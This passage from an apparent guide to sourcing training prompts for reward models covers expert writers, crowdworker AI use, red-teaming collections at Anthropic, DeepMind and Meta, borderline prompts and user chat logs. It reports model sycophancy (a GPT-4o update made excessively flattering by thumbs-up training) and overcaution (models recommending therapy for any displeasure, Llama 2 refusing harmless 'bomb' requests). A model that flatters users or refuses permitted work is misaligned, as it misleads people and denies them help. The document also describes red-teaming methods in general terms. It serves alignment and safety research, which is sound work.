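When annotators judge answers to their own prompts, their comparisons are unreliable if the question is beyond their knowledge. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Workers could have found those errors by clicking the links, but mistakes in a medical or legal answer are much harder to notice.

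Measuring agreement between annotators is a poor way to find hard questions. Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations and found that people who often chose difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because the better answer was harder to identify. A team that drops writers with low agreement will tend to lose the ones who ask hard questions. It would do better to have writers say how confident they are in each judgment, then send the prompts they are unsure about to someone who knows the subject.

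Another option is to hire experts to write the prompts. Chalkidis found few details in developers' documents about how they select and train annotators, so some of the best descriptions come from other projects. The experts who wrote for *Xpertbench* had at least three years of practical experience and passed an exam in their field, then a trial task. They learned in training to distinguish exam questions, which test knowledge, from professional tasks, which resemble their actual work. Each prompt had to describe the work situation, supply the background material and specify what the model should produce. The expert also wrote a reference answer.

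Most of this method would work for preference data, except that reviewers threw out prompts whose answers depended on subjective preference, because a benchmark needs clear scoring. Preference data is most useful for those prompts, so a team adapting the method should keep them and instead check whether the expert can explain a choice between two answers.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes experts writing prompts for preference training. They drew on their own fields, public discussions, questions that often come up in classrooms and communities, and topics that models often handled badly. Some first chose a distinction that a good answer should preserve, then wrote a prompt to test whether models preserved it. The project kept a prompt only if at least one model's answer was unacceptable. Experts then wrote a better answer or edited a model's answer, and the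 project paired the result with the unacceptable one.

When experts test models to find prompts that expose their weaknesses, each comparison has a clear winner, so the experts spend little time on near-ties. However, no pair has two acceptable answers, a case that becomes more common as models improve. The prompts also reflect the weaknesses of the particular models tested, so the team has to repeat the search with newer models.

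### Prompts copied from the web or written with a chatbot

Some annotators submit prompts they didn't write. Scale AI, a data vendor, ran a program called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and text generated with GPT models, according to internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained and Futurism reported on. Many of those contributors still got paid. The program was supposed to employ experts, so the label "expert-written" is unreliable unless someone checks the work.

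The best recent evidence on how often crowdworkers use language models covers free-text work in general, not prompts specifically. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, so newer researchers may be missing cases. But researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to answer the survey.

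Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two estimates of how many workers do this. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions.

The researchers who had noticed AI use relied on these signs most often:

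| Sign | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 63.6% |
| Unusually fast completion | 63.6% |
| Overly fluent or generic text | 43.2% |
| High similarity across workers | 31.8% |
| Formatting markup in the text | 31.8% |

Similarity across workers may be the most useful sign that they used a chatbot to write prompts, because many writers who ask a chatbot for ideas will get similar ones. It also directly reflects the harm, a less varied pool of prompts. Speed is useful too, since a very fast submission is probably low-effort whether or not the worker used AI. Style is weaker evidence, because a careful writer's prose can resemble a chatbot's, and a worker can tell a chatbot to write like a person. Detection software is also unreliable, especially on text that a person and a model wrote together, and only five of the 44 researchers had used it.

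Preventing AI use also has limits. Among researchers who took precautions, two thirds warned workers not to use AI and about a third disabled copying and pasting. Disabling paste doesn't suit prompt writing, because it stops annotators from including the long documents that make many tasks realistic. Instead, the team can supply the documents itself, or record what annotators paste and check suspicious cases. One survey respondent preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks, which makes cheating harder but brings back the problem of too few writers.

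Copied prompts are easier to catch because a team can search the web for a distinctive phrase and compare submissions with public datasets and textbooks. Copying is a problem partly because the model's pretraining data may include the question and its answer, in which case a good answer shows only that the model memorized them.

A total ban on AI may be stricter than a team needs. About 18% of the survey respondents who answered a question on acceptable use mentioned polishing grammar, and a nonnative speaker's prompt may lose little from such polishing. The team is paying for the idea, the situation and the requirements, so it can allow AI help with spelling and grammar, forbid other AI help, and ask writers to disclose what they used without docking their pay for an honest answer.

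### A sample brief

This brief for the rewriting category combines several of these remedies:

1. Choose a message, notice or report that you had to write or fix in the past month.
2. Explain who will read it and what it needs to achieve. Include the text, with names and identifying details changed.
3. Give at least two requirements that anyone could check and one that takes judgment.
4. Don't take the task from a website or a chatbot. You may use a spelling or grammar tool if you tell us.
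5. In a separate box, say what would make you reject an answer.
6. Submit no more than three prompts in this category.

A weak prompt written to this brief might be:

> Make this email more professional: "Hi all, the meeting has moved to Thursday. Thanks."

This prompt is generic and doesn't include who will read the email or what is wrong with the current version. Almost any answer would be acceptable, so a comparison would mostly record whether the annotator likes formal language.

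A strong one might be:

> I manage a building with twelve apartments. I promised tenants the heat would be back Friday, but the part for the boiler is late and it will probably be Wednesday. Please rewrite my notice for the lobby door. Keep it under 100 words and say that people can borrow space heaters from my office between 8 and 6. I've already been wrong once, so don't promise Wednesday, but don't make it sound like I have no idea either. "Residents: The boiler repair is delayed due to circumstances beyond our control. We apologize for any inconvenience."

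Anyone can check whether a notice to tenants keeps to the word limit and gives the office hours. Two notices could do both and still differ in how honest and reassuring they sound, and preference data can capture this kind of difference. The annotator who wrote the prompt also knows the tenants and can judge which notice would work.

If every annotator follows this brief, though, the pool will contain mostly detailed requests, while real users often leave out context. The team can ask annotators to write a second version of some prompts, as they would type it on a phone in a hurry, and put only one of the two versions in the pool.

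## Prompts written to provoke harmful answers

Requests like the notice to tenants teach a reward model very little about safety, because models seldom answer them harmfully. When both answers in a comparison are harmless, the annotator's choice reflects something other than safety, such as tone. If one in a thousand answers to ordinary prompts were harmful, only about 20 of every 10,000 pairs would contain one harmful and one harmless answer. To get more of these pairs, teams pay people to write adversarial prompts, a practice known as red teaming.

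Even models with little safety training rarely produce harmful language unless users try to draw it out. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* for the language model from which DeepMind built Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot. That starting model had only a written example of good conversation to follow.

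Ordinary prompts can also lead a reward model to prefer harmful answers. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer. This is probably because the more helpful answer is usually better for an everyday request but worse for a request to help with a crime. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data learned to handle both kinds of request.

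Adversarial prompts also matter in the reinforcement learning stage. When Glaese and colleagues trained a model on preference scores alone, people liked its answers more, but it broke DeepMind's rules more often. Adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts or penalizing broken rules lowered the violation rate, and doing both lowered it most.

### Listing the harms

Most teams begin with risk categories, the subjects on which a model could do harm. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta grouped them under crime, hateful or harmful behavior, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. It added a second list of attack styles, including several kinds of manipulation and the use of languages other than English. Crossing the two lists produces a grid, so the team can see which combinations have no prompts. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), LLM360, a group that builds openly documented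 models, used eight attack types and more than 120 categories, which makes more than 960 combinations.

DeepMind wrote 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have a body. Harmful answers were too rare to show what the harm rules should cover, so the team based those rules on published research on language model harms and then looked for conversations that broke them.

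*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser approach at Anthropic, in which crowdworkers could attack the models on any topic. Reviewers later tagged a sample of the conversations with up to two of 20 topics each. "Other" was a common tag, which suggests that a fixed list would have missed some harms. But the workers also missed harms that a list could have included. For example, the team saw no attacks that involved writing code, even though the models had trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list with free exploration.

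Quotas by category are useful because models have different weaknesses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, found that the ranking of models under adversarial questions changed from one risk category to another. An overall rate of unsafe answers can hide the category that accounts for most of a model's failures.

### Writing against a live model

Writers need a model to attack, since they can't otherwise tell which prompts work. The three best-documented collections gave them different assignments:

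| Collection | Writer's assignment | Writer's judgment | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Ganguli and colleagues) | Any harmful topic, with a few examples | The more harmful of two answers at each turn, then overall success from 0 to 4 | 38,961 conversations |
| Sparrow (Glaese and colleagues) | One named rule | Whether the model broke the rule | 14,576 conversations |
| Llama 2 (*Llama 2*) | A risk category and an attack style | The safest answer | About 100,000 training samples |

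Anthropic had 324 workers try to provoke harmful answers from its models. Each worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then talked with the model, usually for one to four turns. Anthropic told them to be creative, keep each conversation to one topic and avoid obvious profanity. Workers saw two answers at each turn, which gave them two chances to get a harmful one and produced the comparisons. They didn't know which of several models they were attacking. About 46% of the conversations targeted a single model, because Anthropic wanted comparisons from that model to train the reward model.

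DeepMind gained more control over coverage by assigning one rule at a time. It could also use the data to train a separate model to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule. However, the judgments were not comparisons, and DeepMind collected preferences between answers in another task.

Even adversarial prompts often draw two safe answers or two unsafe ones. In Meta's safety comparisons, only 18% of pairs had one safe and one unsafe answer. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%, so about 44% of all answers were unsafe. If the two answers to a prompt had been independent, roughly half the pairs would have been mixed. Most prompts therefore seem to have consistently drawn either safe answers or unsafe ones. Meta also left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the true share of mixed pairs was somewhat higher.

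Pairs with two safe answers are still useful if the guidelines define a good safe answer. Under Meta's guidelines, the model should first address any immediate danger, then explain the risks, then offer further information where possible. Meta also mixed in 10% helpfulness data when training its safety reward model, which helped most on pairs where both answers were safe.

### Picking the worse answer or the better one

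Anthropic's workers chose the more harmful answer at each turn and continued the conversation from there. This let them explore how badly the models could behave, but Bai and colleagues later regretted it. Every conversation was already harmful after the first turn, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but little about what to do instead.

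Some of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and it advised other teams to have workers mostly choose the better answer.

In early trials at Anthropic, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful answers while choosing the least harmful one, and they made errors. A team could separate the two jobs by asking workers to mark the better answer for the training data, then choose which answer to continue the conversation from, though this would add a judgment to every turn.

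### Checking the attacks and holding some back

Writers' own ratings of success are unreliable. Anthropic's workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same five-point scale the workers had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the original writer was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the writer. Part of the disagreement probably comes from Anthropic's choice not to define "harmful". A team that keeps only successful prompts should therefore have several reviewers judge success against a written policy.

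Developers then set some prompts aside for testing. DeepMind randomly assigned 70% of its conversations to training and 30%, about 4,400, to testing. Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts to evaluate Llama 2, including 623 multi-turn conversations. Models at the time gave unsafe answers more often in multi-turn conversations than to single messages, so testing only single messages would have made them look safer than they were.

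For Llama 3, Meta built test sets of more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language. A team should put all of one writer's attacks in either the training set or the test set, as with InstructGPT's few-shot prompts, because those attacks can be nearly identical.

### Borderline prompts

If every training prompt that mentions explosives is a request for help with a crime, refusing is always the better answer, and the reward model can learn to score refusals highly whenever the subject comes up. Llama 2 sometimes refused harmless requests that contained words such as "bomb". Borderline prompts correct this because they look harmful but aren't. Meta's examples include a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a kind of candy, and a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend who always acts like the main character.

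A borderline prompt is most useful when the pool also contains a harmful prompt with the same subject and vocabulary. For Llama 3, Meta collected borderline prompts that closely resembled its adversarial ones. For example, the harmful prompt might be a request for help getting into somebody else's email account, and its borderline counterpart a request for help getting back into the writer's own. The reward model should prefer a refusal for the first and instructions for the second, so it can't judge both correctly from the subject alone.

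Meta's safety prompts came mostly from people working for data vendors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes their work as prone to errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the safety policy was subtle, and Meta built AI tools to help check it. Labeling the prompts was also hard. When Meta prepared data for Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe prompts and answers, people were only slightly better than a model at labeling prompts, with the clearest advantage on borderline ones. A writer who creates a pair of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, can at least record what makes them different, which gives reviewers something specific to check.

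Meta set the proportions by experiment. It trained models on different mixes of adversarial, borderline and ordinary data, then measured how often each model broke the safety policy and how often it refused harmless requests. (A later section covers over-refusal and its measurement.) Several patterns emerged:

- Harder risk areas needed a higher ratio of borderline prompts.
- The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become comparably safe, because larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones.
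- Safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages. Meta added adversarial and borderline data in each language step by step while watching both error rates, and some languages needed more than others.

Meta didn't give the ratios, and they probably wouldn't suit another model anyway. The full set of safety data made up about a tenth of Llama 2's training samples, and the rest were roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples.

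### Prompts written by models

Prompts written by people to provoke harmful answers are expensive, so teams use models to produce more of them. At LLM360, six experts wrote about 1,200 seed prompts, then guided a 54-person outside team that used language models to help write 50,000 more. For Sparrow, DeepMind had a language model list questions on sensitive subjects, such as medical and legal ones, and used them to start training conversations. For Llama 3, Meta had models vary human seed prompts and also used a search method called Rainbow Teaming, which requires the prompts to differ along several dimensions at once.

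Bai and colleagues expanded their reinforcement learning prompts, both ordinary and adversarial, by showing a model about ten good human-written queries at a time and asking for more. This added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from the human-collected data. Training was about equally efficient on the human-written and model-generated prompts. However, this result measures average progress, which would hardly change if the generated prompts missed a few types of attack.

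Model-written prompts add some kinds of variety more readily than others. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, one of whom had asked models for prompts on specific risk categories. The models covered more topics than people did, but the practitioner considered the human prompts more nuanced and sophisticated. Models are therefore well suited to writing prompts for categories that someone has already defined. They are less likely to find a harm that those categories leave out, and 42 variations on one expert's idea may add little beyond the original. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused published prompts, which also reduces variety because different teams then train and test on the same attacks.

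Models can also write the answers. Chalkidis describes Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model writes answers under a set of stated objectives and training contrasts them with the model's unfiltered answers. This reduces the need for human comparisons but still requires provocative prompts, because the two answers to an ordinary request would be about equally safe.

### Repetition, age and missing expertise

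Writers reuse attacks that work. At Anthropic, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the effective number of writers, by the measure in the previous section, was at most about 78. Some workers repeatedly filled in the blanks of one template. Most were on Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so reusing a template paid better than writing new attacks. Paying by the hour and capping the number of attacks per template would remove much of the incentive to repeat them.

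Attacks become less effective as models improve. During Llama 2's development, each new version resisted on average 90% of the attacks that had worked on the previous one. New attacks also took longer to find. Meta's experts initially found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour against the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 0.45 after several rounds of testing and training. At those rates, 1,000 successful prompts would take about 560 hours of work at first and about 2,200 hours later.

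Anthropic collected 42,000 red-teaming comparisons on its first model and another 2,000 on an intermediate one, but none on the models from the project's final phase, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward model therefore had no examples of how the strongest models answered harmful requests. Teams can reuse old attacks to check that a new model still resists them, but they need new attacks to collect new comparisons.

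Non-experts are least reliable on the most serious risks. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for help with weapons or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure the workers could judge the replies. Annotators have the same problem with medical and legal answers. Anthropic's own staff also found types of attack that don't appear in the crowdworkers' data.

Specialists can fill some of these gaps. More than 350 people tested Llama 2, including experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights, and Meta ran separate tests on weapons. For Llama 3, a team of experts assessed child safety risks, and content specialists worked on risks specific to particular countries. Because experts are scarce, it makes sense to reserve them for these subjects and use crowdworkers for harms that most people can recognize, such as insults.

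### Protecting the writers

Writing and reading this material can distress people. After interviewing professionals who oversee content moderation, Anthropic adopted several protections:

- Instructions described the kinds of content that workers might meet.
- Writers chose their own topics and could avoid any that upset them.
- Anthropic encouraged breaks and switching to less harmful tasks.
- Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it.
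- Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, with no quota, and shared a chat channel with one another and the researchers.

Reviewers reported little distress in a survey. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". But the evidence is weak because the survey was optional, its 49 responses came from a pool of 15 people, and anyone who found the work upsetting may have already left.

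An ethics committee reviewed DeepMind's study, and participants could skip tasks or rules without penalty. In 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%), people who wrote attacks reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar tasks without harmful language. Thirteen of the 209 people who rated finished conversations (6.2%) reported the same. Raters may have fared worse because they saw each conversation before deciding whether to skip it. Some writers felt bad about what they had typed, so DeepMind added a statement acknowledging that the conversations might not reflect their beliefs.

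Protecting participants limits how much data can be collected on sensitive rules. DeepMind set strict budgets for these rules and raised the budgets only if participants didn't report harm. It collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and 284 for the rule against sexual aggression.

Sparrow's training didn't reduce violations of five rules, including those on insults, stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues partly blame the smaller amounts of data. That explanation fits insults, which had 562 ratings, better than medical advice, which had 1,168. The rule on threats had only 517 and isn't among the five. They also blame, among other things, misleading search results, which Sparrow used as evidence for its answers.

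Model-written prompts can spare people from writing about the worst subjects, but someone still has to read many of the answers. If reading is more distressing than writing, a team that automates the writing should spend the savings on previews, shorter shifts and support for its reviewers.

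## Prompts taken from user traffic

People who use a deployed product need answers to the prompts they write, while hired writers usually don't. User traffic also includes tasks that nobody on the team would have thought of. But a few heavy users can dominate it, and it contains only what people already choose to ask the product.

### How OpenAI prepared customers' prompts

InstructGPT's use of traffic is still unusually well documented. Ouyang and colleagues describe these steps:

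1. OpenAI took prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying its models, and only those sent to early versions of InstructGPT. It took none from customers' finished applications.
2. A notice popped up whenever customers used these models, telling them that OpenAI might train later models on their prompts. OpenAI also posted this in its Slack channel for developers.
3. OpenAI removed prompts that largely repeated another prompt.
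4. It kept at most about 200 prompts from each organization.
5. It divided the organizations, rather than the prompts, among the training, validation and test sets.
6. It filtered prompts containing personal information out of the training set.

Taking prompts from the Playground probably made the notice more meaningful, since people typing into a customer's finished app would not have seen a message from OpenAI.

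The fifth step lets the test measure how the model handles use cases it hasn't seen in training. Suppose a travel company sends 150 prompts, each asking for a hotel description based on a few bullet points. If OpenAI had put a random tenth of all prompts in the test set, about 15 of these would have been in it, and the model would have trained on the other 135. A good score would then partly show that the model had learned this company's template. Putting all 150 in the same set avoids this.

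In the main text, Ouyang and colleagues say the cap and the split apply to user IDs, but in the appendix they say both apply to organizations. A team copying the method has to choose one, because an organization with 50 accounts could supply 10,000 prompts under a cap per user ID but only 200 under a cap per organization.

Most customers were far below the cap. The reward model's training set averaged 5.35 prompts per user, so about 5,000 customers wrote its 26,600 customer prompts. The validation set averaged 28 prompts per user, so its 14,400 customer prompts came from only about 500 customers, and a score on it depended heavily on those customers' particular tasks. The final test set averaged 1.81 prompts per user.

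The prompts varied widely in length. In the reinforcement learning set, which came entirely from customers, the median prompt had 62 tokens and the average had 166. A quarter had 19 tokens or fewer, and another quarter had more than 179. Much of this variation comes from the task. The median open question had 18 tokens, while the median summarization request, which usually includes the text to summarize, had 284. The average is a better basis than the median for estimating annotators' total reading time, because the median doesn't reflect how long the longest prompts are.

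### What a cap does to the pool

Suppose a company receives a million prompts from 1,000 organizations, and one of them sends 300,000. That organization supplies about 30% of a random sample. By the measure of effective writers used earlier for annotators, the sample is as concentrated as if 11 equally active organizations had written it. Capping each organization at 200 prompts produces a pool of 200,000, if every organization can supply that many. The large organization's share falls to 0.1%, and the effective number of organizations rises to 1,000.

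The cap also makes the pool less like real traffic. To match traffic again, the team would have to count each of the large organization's 200 prompts 300 times. By the approximation in the worked example of quotas, the overall win rate estimated from all 200,000 prompts would then be only about as precise as one from 2,200 unweighted prompts. The cap therefore suits a team that wants a model to handle many customers' tasks, but a team estimating average satisfaction per request should take a separate random sample.

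One option between these extremes is to sample from each organization in proportion to the square root of its traffic. If the other 999 organizations sent about 700 prompts each, the large one would then supply about 2% of the pool.

### What people ask for now

OpenAI and Anthropic use models to classify their users' requests, and publish the statistics. The best-known study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and a Harvard economist. It covers 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. All the messages came from adults on consumer plans.

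OpenAI has since continued the series on a site called Signals, where *Signals individual data* (2026) runs through September 2026. The table compares the earlier figures with the newer ones, which come from Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and Southern (2026), *ChatGPT Data*.

| Type of message | 2025 study | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 28.1% |
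| Writing | 28.1% | 21% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | about 20% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 4.6% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. The 2025 study picked one message from each sampled conversation, while Signals samples from all messages, which gives long conversations more weight (OpenAI, *Download data and methodology*). Signals is more reliable for trends, and its data show the share of writing falling from 34% in July 2024 to 21%. The share of work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, according to Rijo's companion article, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026).

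These categories are too broad to use directly as quotas. Another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), based on conversations that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated, points out that "seeking information" covers interpreting symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions, which need different annotators.

The mix also differs greatly between products. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product Claude.ai and its API in February. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of the Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic sorts conversations by occupational task and OpenAI by topic, which explains some, but probably not most, of the gap with ChatGPT's 4.6%. A developer that sets its quotas from another company's published shares could therefore end up with a mix of prompts very different from its own users'.

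The mix of prompts also depends on when they are sampled. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on break. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A pool drawn from a single week will reflect these swings, so sampling a little traffic from every week of the year is better.

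Prompts to agents can look different from prompts in chats. According to the June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt. (The chat figure includes Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.) Most prompts from the chats would therefore make sense only with the earlier conversation attached. The typical Claude Code session has only one instruction, and annotators would have to compare two finished articles.

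### Who is missing

Business customers are the largest gap in the user prompts available to OpenAI for training. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI doesn't train on prompts from its business plans or API unless the organization opts in. The default therefore excludes traffic from the API, which supplied InstructGPT's prompts.

Many professional tasks probably fall into this gap. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in Anthropic's API, as programmers moved to tools such as Claude Code. A developer that trained only on chat traffic would see programming become less common in its data while its customers did more of it elsewhere.

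People who opt out are missing as well. OpenAI lets individual users turn off training on their conversations, and Signals excludes those users, along with deleted conversations, banned accounts and anyone who reports being under 18. The published statistics therefore can't show whether people who opt out ask for different things. They may handle more confidential material, such as medical records or contracts, but a company would need a survey or hired writers to find out.

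Traffic also contains no prompts from people who don't use the product. ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and more than a billion people use it now. Newcomers tend to ask for different things than early users. People who had joined Claude a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. InstructGPT's prompts were almost all in English, but by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

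The hardest gap to see in user traffic is tasks that users have given up on. Suppose someone asks a model three times to fix a spreadsheet formula, gets a wrong answer each time, and never asks again. If many people do the same, the task makes up less of the prompt pool because the model is bad at it. The reward model's loss then gives the task less weight, and later models may stay bad at it.

It is hard to measure how often this happens. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even on the same tasks. The company noted that users might be learning to use Claude better, but also that it doesn't observe people who signed up and then left. Presumably many left because Claude didn't help them.

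There is better evidence that users' requests change with a model's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues had to pay contractors to write InstructGPT's first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the older GPT-3 models. Once OpenAI offered a model trained to follow instructions, customers supplied most of the prompts. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026.

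To look for abandoned tasks, a team can ask former users what they stopped asking for, or have annotators write down tasks an assistant recently failed to do for them. It can also keep old prompts that got bad responses and try them on each new model, even after users have stopped sending similar ones.

### Published logs for teams without a product

Academic groups and small companies often have no traffic of their own, so they use conversations that others have published. How each log was gathered affects whose conversations it contains.

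ShareGPT was a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes training Vicuna, an early open chatbot, on conversations downloaded through the site's public interface. People presumably shared conversations that were impressive, useful or funny, so embarrassing conversations and dull requests with mediocre answers were less likely to appear.

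Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models without registering. Users consented through the site's terms of use. They report that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They clustered the English prompts by topic and found that most were about coding and software. Two of the 20 clusters contained many prompts built on the same template, possibly submitted by a script.

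The same website hosted Chatbot Arena, where visitors typed a prompt, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. The 2023 release contains 33,000 of these conversations and their votes, from about 13,400 users. Conversations averaged only 1.2 turns. Visitors came to compare models, so they had an incentive to ask questions that would distinguish them and less reason to continue after voting. Visitors also repeat one another's test questions, and teams should remove these duplicates before training.

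Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the AI platform Hugging Face. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree, on two separate screens, to the release of their conversations. The dataset contains just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024.

*Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, notes that free, anonymous access might encourage sensitive or forbidden requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that this access may have attracted people who had lower incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned. Russia and China together account for about a quarter of the conversations. The paper also cites research showing that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Bing Copilot logs.

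Zhao and colleagues calculated these figures for three of the logs:

| Log | Conversations | Average prompt, in tokens | English turns | User turns flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 94 | 92% | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 70 | 78% | 3.08% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 296 | 53% | 6.05% |

The last column comes from OpenAI's moderation tool. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user turns it flagged were sexual. ShareGPT's low figure is consistent with people posting only what they were happy for others to see. A team that wants adversarial prompts could take some from WildChat, but they are less varied than the counts suggest. One jailbreak prompt (text meant to get around a model's safety training) appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

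Creative and other writing made up about 62% of a sample of WildChat's English conversations, and coding made up only 6.7%. LMSYS-Chat-1M is nearly the same size and covers an overlapping period, but its main subject was software. Neither dataset's mix of topics is close to that of ChatGPT's own traffic. Mixing the two would give a broader pool of prompts, but there is no reason to think their biases would cancel out.

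A team can also limit how many prompts it takes from each WildChat user, as OpenAI did with its customers, because each conversation includes the user's hashed IP address. These addresses identify users imperfectly, since some change even during a conversation. LMSYS-Chat-1M's records include the model, text, language and moderation results, but nothing that identifies the user, so a per-user cap isn't possible.

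All of these logs contain requests made to models from 2023 or early 2024. *ShareChat* (2025) is newer and covers five chatbot services, but unevenly. In one of its analyses, 72% of the conversations came from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude.

Old chat logs are more useful for their prompts than for their answers. Zheng and colleagues argued that the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M were valuable on their own and that other teams could generate new answers to them. OpenAI's researchers don't read users' messages for Signals, so they checked their classifiers against human labels on public WildChat conversations.

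### The user's prompt and the user's rating

When a team reuses a user's prompt, it generates new answers and pays annotators to compare them under its guidelines, so the user contributes only the request. Many products also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When a team trains on these, the user judges the answers too.

A thumbs-up doesn't fit the reward model's loss, which compares two answers to the same prompt. If users approve 90% of answers about recipes and 50% of answers about taxes, the tax answers might be worse, or tax questions might be more frustrating. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this ambiguity. To use ratings, a team has to pair each rated answer with another one or train a separate model to predict approval.

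Few users rate answers, and those who do may not be typical. They also judge answers on what they can see at the time. They can tell at once whether an answer is friendly and confident, but may not discover for weeks that its tax advice was wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem.

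Zheng and colleagues trained one model on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected using user votes. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability scored out of 10, the first model scored 6.03 and the second 5.86. They attributed the gap to the quality of the open models' answers and suggested keeping good prompts and generating better answers to them. The gap is small, and the second model also had less training data (19 million tokens against 33 million).

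Users also give feedback in words, for example by writing "that's not what I asked". *WildFeedback* (2024) used a GPT model to detect such reactions in conversations. Measured against human labels, the model caught about 74% of the cases where users were satisfied but only 48% of those where they were dissatisfied. When it flagged dissatisfaction, it was right 83% of the time. A pool of prompts flagged for dissatisfaction would miss about half of the complaints, but most of its prompts would come from exchanges where the user was dissatisfied. Annotators could then compare new answers to those prompts, so the team would use complaints to choose prompts but not to judge which answer is better.

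## Consent and the law on using people's conversations

Someone who types a question into a chatbot may not expect a stranger to read it later or a company to train on it. InstructGPT's customers saw a notice each time they used the models. Today's consumer chatbots mostly rely on an account setting that a user sees once, if at all, so the company's default usually determines whether a prompt may enter the pool.

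### What four providers do by default

The table draws on OpenAI's explanation of how it trains on users' data (updated in March 2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (updated in October 2026), and the US version of Meta's *Privacy Policy* (in effect since December 2025).

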